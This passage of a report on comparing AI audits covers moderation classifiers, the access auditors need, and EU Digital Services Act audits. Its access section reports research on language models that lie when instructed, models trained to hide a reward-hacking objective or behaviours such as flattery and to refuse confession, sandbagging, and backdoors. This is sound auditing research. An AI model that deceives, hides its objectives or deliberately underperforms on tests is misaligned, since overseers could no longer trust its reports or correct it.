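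Statistical methods might eventually make results from separate tests easier to compare. If two auditors shared some items and ran them on the same systems, the mixed models that NIST has tried on benchmark data could in principle put the difficulty of their private items on one scale, much as examiners adjust scores when one year's exam is harder. The method would need a good number of shared items, and it would still fail if the two tests measured different things.

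### Which parts carry over to moderation classifiers

Separating scoring from elicitation also works well for moderation classifiers. Scoring covers the labels and the error-rate formulas, which should be the same for every product. Elicitation covers the threshold, the written policy if the classifier accepts one, and the choice of which categories count. An auditor can test each product as its company delivers it or tune each one for its best performance, and should report which approach they used.

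Here too, the auditor should choose the threshold on one set of posts and measure the error rates on another, without adjusting the threshold afterward. A threshold chosen on the same posts used to measure the error rates will usually look better than it should.

In the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, the standard harness discarded old messages. Perspective similarly ignored everything after the first 501 characters. In both cases, a limit on the system's input looked like a limit on its ability. An auditor can check a classifier for such limits by moving the same hateful sentence from the beginning of a long post to the end. If the score drops sharply, the classifier probably didn't process the sentence.

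Contamination is just as likely with classifiers, since their developers can train on public hate-speech datasets. Repeated tries matter less, because an ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score. A guard model that writes out its reasoning may give different scores, so the auditor should run a sample of items several times before relying on one try. Test recognition is probably a smaller worry for a simple classifier, which has no goals to protect. But it may have learned that neat template sentences are usually hateful, which would make it do better on a template test than on real users' untidy posts.

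## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Almost every test described so far used only what a customer could get, such as a chatbot's answers or a classifier's scores. Auditors often ask for more, such as access to the model's internals or training data, and companies often refuse. Several experiments have measured how much this extra access helps. The benefit depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for, and in a few cases more access made the audit worse.

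### The levels of access

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input.

| What the auditor gets | Chatbot | Moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The reply to each prompt | A verdict on each text, such as "harmful" |
| Scores or word probabilities | The probability the model gave each word of its reply | The number behind the verdict, which lets the auditor try every threshold |
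| Activations | The model's internal state as it reads a prompt and writes a reply | The classifier's internal state as it reads a post |
| Weights | The chance to retrain the model, or to calculate which wording will defeat its safeguards | The chance to calculate which small change gets a hateful post through |
| Training data and documents | Training texts, hidden instructions, internal test results | Labelled posts, instructions to labellers, recommended thresholds |

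In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call access to inputs and outputs "black-box", limited access to the inner workings "grey-box", and full access "white-box". They put access to training data and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box", because an auditor can have a company's records without the model's weights, or the reverse.

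These names are popular, but papers use them inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training the model further on the auditor's own examples) as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mostly count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a company's logs and prompts but can't see inside the model at all.

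The same access can also rank differently for the two kinds of product. Charnock and colleagues list three ways to open a chatbot's safety filters to an evaluator: let the evaluator switch them off, show their responses, or allow them to be inspected and tested separately from the chatbot. They class the separate testing as white-box, the top level for a chatbot audit. But Hartmann and colleagues sent texts straight to OpenAI's moderation classifier, a filter for ChatGPT, with an ordinary customer's access, the bottom level for a classifier audit.

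### Three tasks with adjustable access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained the probe on examples with known answers to produce a finding from whatever an auditor could see of a model, then scored it on new examples.

The experiments varied access, data and compute. Access went from outputs to scores to the model's hidden layers (the stages between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe. Each combination had 64 runs.

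**Estimating a fairness gap** meant finding the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, and rewarded or penalised the gap during training to vary its size. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

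This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. Subtracting one average from the other gives a standard error of up to 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group, and up to 1 point with 5,000. Auditors of moderation services can often run that many queries, as Hartmann and colleagues could. To learn whether a classifier flags posts about one group more often than posts about another, they would probably gain more from extra queries than from access to its internals.

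**Detecting misreported responses** meant catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this. To make the fraud hard to spot, they chose as the substitute the nearest input with the opposite prediction and similar confidence.

A probe given only predictions had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Averaged over the different amounts of data and compute, adding the score raised the area by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

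Access was decisive here, but the figures average only about 0.69 even with everything visible. That average includes the weakest probes, but 0.69 is still far from reliable.

For a public moderation service, an auditor can run an easier check that the experiment didn't include, which is to send the same texts from the audit account and from an ordinary customer's account. Different scores would suggest that the accounts reach different versions or settings. This would catch a company that treats its auditor differently from its customers, but not one that deceives everyone.

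**Detecting lies** involved four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model had judged whether statements were true, after an instruction to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average areas under the curve:

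| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, giving the auditor access to one hidden layer added 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Results differed a lot among the four models. With only the text of the reply, the area was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Two developers could therefore give their auditors the same access, and one audit would still be much more likely to miss a lie than the other.

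The researchers then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training examples. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, under such pressure, it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

With all the data and access, the probes' area under the curve fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to an average of 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For answers changed under pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. On this kind of lie, the probes did best with word probabilities and slightly worse when they also saw hidden layers. More training data often hurt too. Beyond about 560 transcripts, probes with hidden layers kept improving on familiar lies but got worse on unfamiliar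 ones. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned details specific to lies told on instruction. An auditor who reports a lie detector's accuracy should therefore say which lies it was tested on, because similar probes can score anywhere from 0.49 to 0.99 depending on the kind of lie.

### An exchange rate between resources

Goyal and colleagues drew their results as a contour map, on which each line joins the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. A line might run from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, so an auditor could trade one resource for the other at what the researchers call an "exchange rate". If the line runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

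On average, lie detection worked slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90), although for Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers. In the misreporting task, an auditor who saw only predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries.

Companies and auditors could use this trade-off to negotiate access. A company that won't expose activations could offer more queries instead, in audits where queries help. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, writing that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misehave, which they think would be very hard to find from outputs, even with the full training dataset. They do accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation.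 Their view conflicts only partly with the experiments, which found a trade-off on some tasks but not others and didn't include backdoors.

These rates are not suitable for a contract. The probes are a poor substitute for people, who can follow a hunch when choosing the next query. Another method might also do better with the same resources, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve. However, the contour maps show the best of 64 runs as measured on the test data, which overstates the probe's performance in the same way as tuning a prompt on the final test items.

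Two of the three tasks also used tiny classifiers with five input features, whereas a moderation classifier has to read any text. Access stopped at hidden layers, so the experiments don't cover fine-tuning, training data or documents. To trace the curves, researchers need every level of access plus examples with known answers, so they have to work out a rate on open models and hope that it holds for a closed one. The gap between Mistral and Gemma suggests that a rate from one model often won't hold for another.

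### Hidden objectives and planted flaws

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the scores are meant to encourage. Teams of human auditors who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access did not.

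This is probably the most direct evidence for deep access, but it is limited. Only one team had API access alone, and it may have failed because of bad luck or a lack of skill. The weights and training data were also provided together, so the result can't show which of them mattered, and a company might be much more willing to share one than the other. But a later game also supports deep access, because black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

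Sheshadri and colleagues got a rather different result with many more models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

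| Tools | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools needed access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did worse than ordinary chat on the models trained most effectively against confessing. The "more honest" models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

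The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might make better use of activations. The most successful tools let the investigator abandon the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply, and a commercial chatbot may allow neither. Sheshadri and colleagues call both this and ordinary chat "black-box" access, so the same label covers success rates of 35.5% and 58.0%.

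With simpler models, an auditor may need little more than queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk. The auditor could only send in patient data and read the scores, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two networks, the researchers also gave it the weights, but this hardly improved its descriptions.

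It also reported many other problems, and of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Publishing such a list unchecked would be unfair to the company. These models also have only 25 inputs, so queries can cover them far better than they could cover a classifier that has to judge any possible post.

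### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Testing outputs can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Backdoors and other rare failures are easy to miss. The auditor also can't separate a model from its filters using outputs alone, so a harmless answer might come from a safe model or from a dangerous one behind a good filter. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt will do the most damage. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

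Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators also need white-box access because models can recognise tests. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it asks for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The experiments weaken the argument for deeper access at one step, but don't refute it. An auditor with the weights can run every query that an auditor without them can, so deeper access always permits more methods. But auditors with deeper access don't necessarily find more. They may spend their time on noisy tools, as the agent in *AuditBench* did, or train a detector that works only on familiar cases.

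Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum. They point out that outputs show how the system would really behave, and that the method works whatever is inside the system. The second point matters a great deal for comparing developers, because anyone can send the same prompts to all four, whereas Goyal and colleagues had to train a separate lie detector for each language model.

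### Trade secrets and privacy

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to protect. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so their weights are valuable, and a thief could also misuse them. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design. Training data may include legally protected personal information. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them.

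Developers may also have motives that deserve less sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or be vague about which version of a model it submitted so that it can sell a different one. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

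Auditors also have secrets, such as their test items. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs something the other wants to keep private. They find that existing arrangements rarely protect the auditor.

Measures that protect users' privacy can also damage an audit. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated fairness audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other healthcare coverage. They compared summary statistics with individual records, both with and without the model's outputs. Removing or anonymising information in the individual records could sharply increase the auditor's errors. A company that removes who wrote a post and whom it addressed from a moderation classifier's records may protect its users, but it also removes what an auditor needs to compare groups.

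A company can give an auditor deep access without handing over a copy of the model. The auditor can develop programs on a mock version, then have them run on the company's servers. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or in what Brundage and colleagues call "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. However, some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, and secure interfaces are still a research problem. Even so, the trade-secret objection is much stronger against releasing the weights than against letting an auditor run agreed calculations on the company's machines.

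### Findings at different levels are different measurements

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that two auditors never raise a false alarm. One auditor's method finds the behaviour 35.5% of the time and the other's finds it 58% of the time, as in *AuditBench*. If both auditors report finding nothing, the first report lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 6.7%, and the second lowers it to 4.5%. If an auditor checks for misreported responses using predictions alone, a clean report doesn't lower the chance at all.

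Positive findings need less adjustment. If a chatbot gives instructions for a crime, it doesn't matter whether the auditor found the prompt by guesswork or by calculation from the weights. But if an auditor fine-tunes the model or alters its activations, the resulting share of harmful answers is not one that ordinary users of the chatbot will encounter, though it may be good evidence of what a malicious person could make the model do. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' condition that two numbers must estimate comparable quantities, that share can't be compared with a rate from ordinary prompts.

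A standard should therefore require auditors to report the access behind every finding, in more detail than "black-box" or "white-box". Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, and Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and compute together. For a chatbot, auditors would have to state whether the filters were on, whether they could write the start of a reply, and what they could see or change inside the model. For a classifier, they would have to state whether they saw verdicts or scores.

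Auditors with deep access could also make their work comparable with other auditors' with little extra work. They could run the outputs-only tests and publish those results separately before using their deeper access. Readers could then compare these results with those of auditors who had access only to outputs, and see what the deeper access added.

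## The yearly audits of large platforms under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires the biggest services to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. It entitles these auditors to most of the access that auditors of AI models ask for. Every auditor uses the same template and chooses from the same three verdicts. Nineteen services published a first round of reports at the end of 2024, a second round followed in November 2025, and a third is appearing now. This is the largest trial so far of compulsory, published audits, but its results are still very hard to compare.

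### What the law requires

Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the strictest rules apply to services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines" and enforces the rules against them. Article 37 requires each one to have an auditor assess its compliance at least once a year. Their duties range from publishing a contact address to reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

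*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it must provide all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and give the auditor access to its computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. An auditor could therefore test a moderation classifier on labelled data inside the company, which outside researchers can rarely do.

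The auditor has to reach its conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. It gives no number. The possible verdicts are as follows:

| Verdict | On one obligation | On the whole audit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied | Every obligation is positive |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion | At least one obligation has comments and none is negative |
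| Negative | The company did not comply | At least one obligation is negative |

An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because it is negative whether a company fails one obligation out of 80 or 40 of them. A company with a 98% chance of passing each of 80 obligations, independently of the others, would still get a negative overall opinion 80% of the time. Any useful comparison has to use the verdicts on individual obligations.

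The regulation distinguishes two ways of gathering evidence. A "test" is a measurement, experiment or other check, and may involve an algorithmic system such as a feed or a classifier. In a "substantive analytical procedure", the auditor assesses information to infer whether the company complies. For every obligation, the auditor must test the company's internal controls, meaning its own procedures for staying within the law. It must test whether the company meets the obligation only if it has "reasonable doubts" or thinks a test necessary. Otherwise, it can pass a recommendation system by assessing information about it, without testing the system itself.

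Other rules would make audits easier to compare if auditors followed them fully. The report must include the criteria for each obligation, the materiality threshold (how large an error would change the conclusion), the reasons for the sample size, and the results of any tests. When analysing risks, the auditor must also consider any published audits of similar services. However, the auditor defines the criteria using information from the company, including the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself. If two companies supply different benchmarks, the same verdict can mean different things.

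### Verdicts by platform and auditor

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen reports for the DSA Observatory, a project at the University of Amsterdam. He concentrated on Articles 34 and 35, under which companies must assess and reduce systemic risks. Annabell, in *DSA Audits*, compared the eight social media reports on a much narrower duty, Article 26(2), which requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial. Together they give this picture of the first round:

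| Platform | Auditor | Systemic risk | Declaring commercial posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | No opinion on the main duties | Positive with comments |
| Instagram | EY | No opinion on the main duties | Positive |
| YouTube | EY | Positive, some with comments possible | Positive with comments |
| Pinterest | EY | Positive, some with comments possible | Positive |
| Snapchat | EY | Positive, some with comments possible | Positive |
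| LinkedIn | Deloitte | Positive, some with comments possible | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | No opinion on the main duties | Positive with comments |
| X | FTI Consulting | Two negative, one positive with comments, one without a conclusion | Positive with comments |

Of the nineteen services, only X received a negative verdict on systemic risk. AliExpress, which KPMG audited, was the fourth service without an opinion on the main risk duties. In the second round, every service except AliExpress and X kept its auditor.

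The third round is too recent for a full count. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that some documents had yet to appear. It reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. FTI had also failed X on protecting minors in 2024. FTI may be a stricter auditor, or it may have had less compliant clients, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which.

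### Eight passes on one obligation

Article 26(2) ought to be an easy case for comparison. A platform must give users a way to declare commercial content, and must show that declaration clearly to other users. All eight platforms passed, but Annabell found that their auditors had done very different things to reach that verdict:

| What the auditor did | Number of platforms |
|---|---|
| Asked managers or the staff responsible | 8 |
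| Checked that users could reach the disclosure label | 7 |
| Inspected the code behind the label | 5 |
| Checked that the label was visible on the interface | 5 |
| Tested the related IT controls | 5 |
| Read the platform's policy on commercial content | 4 |
| Examined how a sample of posts used the label | 2 |
| Checked the label's translation into EU languages | 2 |

The only step common to all eight audits was asking the company. (X has no disclosure label, and expects users to add hashtags such as #ad, so some of the other steps could not apply to it.)

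Some of these differences come from different readings of the duty. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked the translations, which suggests it considered language part of making a label clear. FTI criticised X for relying on users to report undeclared advertising, although Annabell thinks Article 26(2) only requires a tool for declaring advertising. For Pinterest, EY described the labels on advertisements but did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest offers to influencers, so it may have examined the wrong feature.

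Even the same auditor treated two Meta platforms inconsistently. EY told Facebook to keep a list of every place where commercial content can appear but did not tell Instagram to, though both show such content in many places.

The samples were also hard to interpret. None of EY's five reports gives a sample size for this duty, and Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was a single video. One example may be enough to show that a button exists and works the same way for everybody, but not how reliably the platform displays the label across phones, browsers and types of post. EY found such a difference on YouTube, where the mobile app lacked a disclosure option that the website had.

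All eight platforms may comply, but Annabell and her colleagues had earlier found the disclosure tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube too hard to find or see. Because all eight passed, a buyer or regulator can learn almost nothing from the results about which platform handles paid posts best.

The companies' responses also show how weak a pass with comments can be. Facebook promised to build the list, TikTok to assess its IT risks, and YouTube to add the missing option to its app. X declined to add a label, arguing in part that the auditor's conclusion had been positive.

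### Checking the paperwork on systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 matter more for an audit of AI because they cover how a company's algorithms affect people. Albert found that the auditors mostly confirmed that a company had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a measure against it, and had policies that met the law's formal requirements.

A company must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. They did not suggest that any particular feature should have had one, which would have required their own view of what counts as critical.

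In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel found the same approach in EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind each risk score, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned them. An auditor working this way could confirm that a company followed its own method when it rated a risk as "medium", without learning whether the risk was medium.

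Under the regulation, auditors must analyse whether a company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how it dealt with each risk before and after it introduced them. For a moderation classifier, this could mean running the same labelled posts through the old and new versions and publishing both pairs of error rates. Holznagel accepts, though, that the regulation's many other instructions on risk are mainly about how the company carried out its assessment, which may have encouraged auditors to check only that.

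### Little testing of algorithms

EY's report on YouTube states that EY gives no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the service's algorithmic systems, because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain the biases of their programmers. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn have similar statements. Holznagel calls this "a white flag". The criticism seems fair, because the possibility that a system does not work as intended is a good reason to audit it.

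For recommendation systems, EY compared YouTube's internal documentation and code with the published list of the main factors that determine what users see. This could show whether the company had described its system falsely, but not how often the system recommends harmful videos to a 13-year-old.

The tests of moderation were also modest. To check that Facebook promptly confirms reports of illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that Facebook had sent an automatic confirmation. Holznagel found no sign of broad empirical testing, such as sending many reports and measuring how the platform handles them, as evaluators of an older German law had done. In his view, even a tester with a phone could have found things that the auditors missed. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Campaigners had complained that this option was "non-sticky" on Facebook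 and Instagram, but EY's reports did not raise the problem.

The reports did make public some definitions that companies had kept private. Facebook considers complaint handling timely if it takes no more than 72 hours. It defines "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven infringements in a year, for which the penalty starts with a 24-hour block. These details are useful to regulators, and they also show that the auditor was measuring Facebook's compliance with its own definitions.

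### Gaps where the Commission is investigating

Several auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. They followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The firms argue that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen, which could change their conclusion.

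This reasoning has some merit, because an auditor should not claim more assurance than it has. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests, and Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. An auditor could give its opinion on the evidence it had and note that the Commission might have more. Albert suspects that the firms are really worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and adds that the Commission has not yet formally addressed the practice.

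The gaps are worse for comparing platforms than random missing data would be. The Commission investigates where it suspects a breach, so the missing verdicts are probably the ones most likely to be negative. Leaving them out makes a platform look more compliant, just as discarding disputed posts makes a classifier look more accurate.

### X under two auditors

Of these audits, FTI's and BDO's audits of X come closest to a repeat measurement. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* contains FTI's findings for the year to 23 August 2024. X then hired BDO, whose *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers the following ten months.

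FTI's table has 82 verdicts: 44 positive, 27 positive with comments, nine negative, and two without a conclusion. BDO lists 75 obligations and gave no negative verdicts, but it did not judge 10 obligations that the Commission was investigating, and for another 14 it found no cases to test.

Yet the overall opinion was negative both times, so a reader who saw only that would conclude that nothing had changed. FTI's opinion followed from its nine negative verdicts, as the regulation prescribes. BDO explained that it would have chosen "positive with comments" if not for the ten obligations that it couldn't judge. The regulation allows a negative overall opinion only where at least one obligation is negative, and BDO found none negative, so its opinion does not fit the scale.

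The picture is very different for single obligations. Between Article 11 and Article 28(1), both firms judged 47 of them:

| FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025: positive | BDO, 2025: positive with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 19 | 4 |
| Positive with comments | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 | 0 |

The verdict improved on 21 of the 47 obligations, stayed the same on 22 and got worse on four. BDO had found no cases to test for those four. It gave all seven of its "positive with comments" verdicts in this range for that reason, although the regulation reserves the phrase for remarks on benchmarks and suggested improvements. BDO made no recommendations on any of the 47 obligations. The two sets of verdicts agreed no more than would be expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of about zero), largely because BDO gave nearly every obligation the same verdict.

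X may have improved, of course. It had a year to respond to the first audit, and had fixed some problems while FTI was still working. The reasons behind the verdicts help to separate a change in the platform from a change in the auditor:

| Obligation | FTI's reasons | BDO's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4): enforce rules fairly | With comments: accounts with many followers or "verified" status seemed to get different treatment | Positive: X's policies contained suitable language and procedures |
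| 15(1): report on moderation | Negative: too little detail on automated tools, including their accuracy | Positive: the report covered the use of automated tools |
| 24(1): report disputes and suspensions | Negative: figures were missing | Positive: the figures were there |
| 26(2): let users declare commercial posts | With comments: X should consider adding a label | Positive: users could add hashtags such as #ad |
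| 27(2): explain recommendations | Negative: the explanation was unclear and incomplete | Positive: the public documentation contained the required explanation |
| 28(1): protect minors | Negative: X relied on the age that users gave and lacked strong age checks | Positive: X removed users under 13 and restricted advertising to those under 18 |

X appears to have made a real improvement on the figures that were missing under Article 24(1). On commercial posts, however, X had refused to add a label and still relied on hashtags, so the better verdict reflects the auditor's judgment rather than a change by X. X may not have changed between the two verdicts on minors either. FTI's complaint was about children who lie about their age, and removing accounts that X knows belong to children under 13 does not address that.

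Article 15(1), the provision that applies most directly to moderation classifiers, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. FTI failed X on this obligation partly because that information was missing. BDO listed eleven checks for the same obligation, none of which mentions accuracy or error rates. X may have added the figures in the meantime, but BDO's checks would not show whether it did.

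The criteria also moved. BDO used a definition under which enforcing rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" meant acting in accordance with X's own policies. X could satisfy that definition by following an unfair policy. Under Article 14(1), BDO even wrote that X had "partially complied" and still recorded a positive verdict, perhaps through a drafting error. (FTI's report has errors of its own. Its table prints the text of one obligation twice, with a negative verdict the first time and a positive one the second. The negative verdict probably belongs to Article 16(3), and the count above treats it that way.)

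The two firms also used different standards of proof. FTI followed guidelines for auditing information systems and defined reasonable assurance as comfort that is "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". BDO used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. In the field for the materiality threshold, BDO wrote for all 47 obligations that it had applied none. For the duty to name a contact point, FTI filled that field with a list of its sources. A reader therefore can't tell how much non-compliance either firm would have tolerated.

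FTI was the stricter auditor and probably the better one on risk. It faulted X for not properly assessing how its recommendation systems, moderation and advertising contribute to systemic risks, a duty that BDO did not judge. But FTI may have been wrong about transparency. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including those on its advertising archive and on researchers' access to public data. FTI had passed X on both, with comments on the archive. The Commission may have relied on evidence from a different period, but its decision is the best available check on the auditors' conclusions.

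Albert sees the change of auditor as a sign that a company can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules require rotation, so the change alone does not show why the company switched. The audits would have been easier to compare if BDO had repeated some of FTI's checks and explained each verdict that changed. The regulation tells auditors to take earlier audits into account when they analyse risks, but does not require them to explain changed verdicts.

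### The auditors' and platforms' defence

Auditors and companies can fairly argue that the duties are vague. The DSA uses words such as "promptly", "frequently" and "effective" without setting numerical thresholds, and the duties on systemic risk were new and had no settled benchmarks. When X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, it cited uncertainty about what the law required, the Commission's open investigation, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

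The auditing firms have also tried to avoid interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta rules out opinions on what the law means, and EY's report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. BDO's report on X warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring, including different benchmarks, can produce "materially different measurements", which means another competent auditor might have reached a different result.

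Holznagel thinks an auditor who has to assess compliance with the law must decide what the law requires, even when it is vague. He expects auditors to disagree at first, as lower courts do, and thinks the disagreement would help everyone work out what the duties mean.

An auditor can measure how long a company takes to handle complaints without defining "timely". If every auditor published the median handling time and the time within which 95% of complaints were finished, readers could apply their own definition. Auditors could also publish error rates for automated moderation, which would be comparable if they all used the same labelled posts. For duties that are hard to measure, such as protecting civic debate, auditors would still have to use judgement and give their reasons.

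Common guidance also seems to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their own child-protection processes with these guidelines, which they did not do in the previous round. This gives auditors one document to check all the platforms against, though it doesn't by itself make the platforms safer.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

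On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million.

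Under the regulation, the first audit period starts four months after a company receives notice of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. If OpenAI received notice on the day of the announcement, its audit period begins at the end of December 2026 and the report is due by about the end of December 2027. Companies then have up to three months to publish, so the public may not see the report until March 2028. X's first audit followed the same pattern. Its audit period started in August 2023, and the report was published in late 2024.

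It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this audit will cover. The designation concerns a search engine, but ChatGPT, which the Commission calls a "hybrid service", can answer either by searching the web or from what the model learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessment. If it doesn't, the auditor might have to examine a wrong answer about voting rules when ChatGPT had searched the web for it but ignore the same answer when it had not, though few users would see the difference.

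The audit of ChatGPT will probably focus heavily on Articles 34 and 35, the duties for which earlier auditors offered the least evidence. Many of the more concrete duties in X's audits, such as those on handling complaints and protecting minors, apply to hosting services or online platforms, but ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. Some concrete duties still apply, including keeping an archive of the advertisements that OpenAI has begun to sell in Europe.

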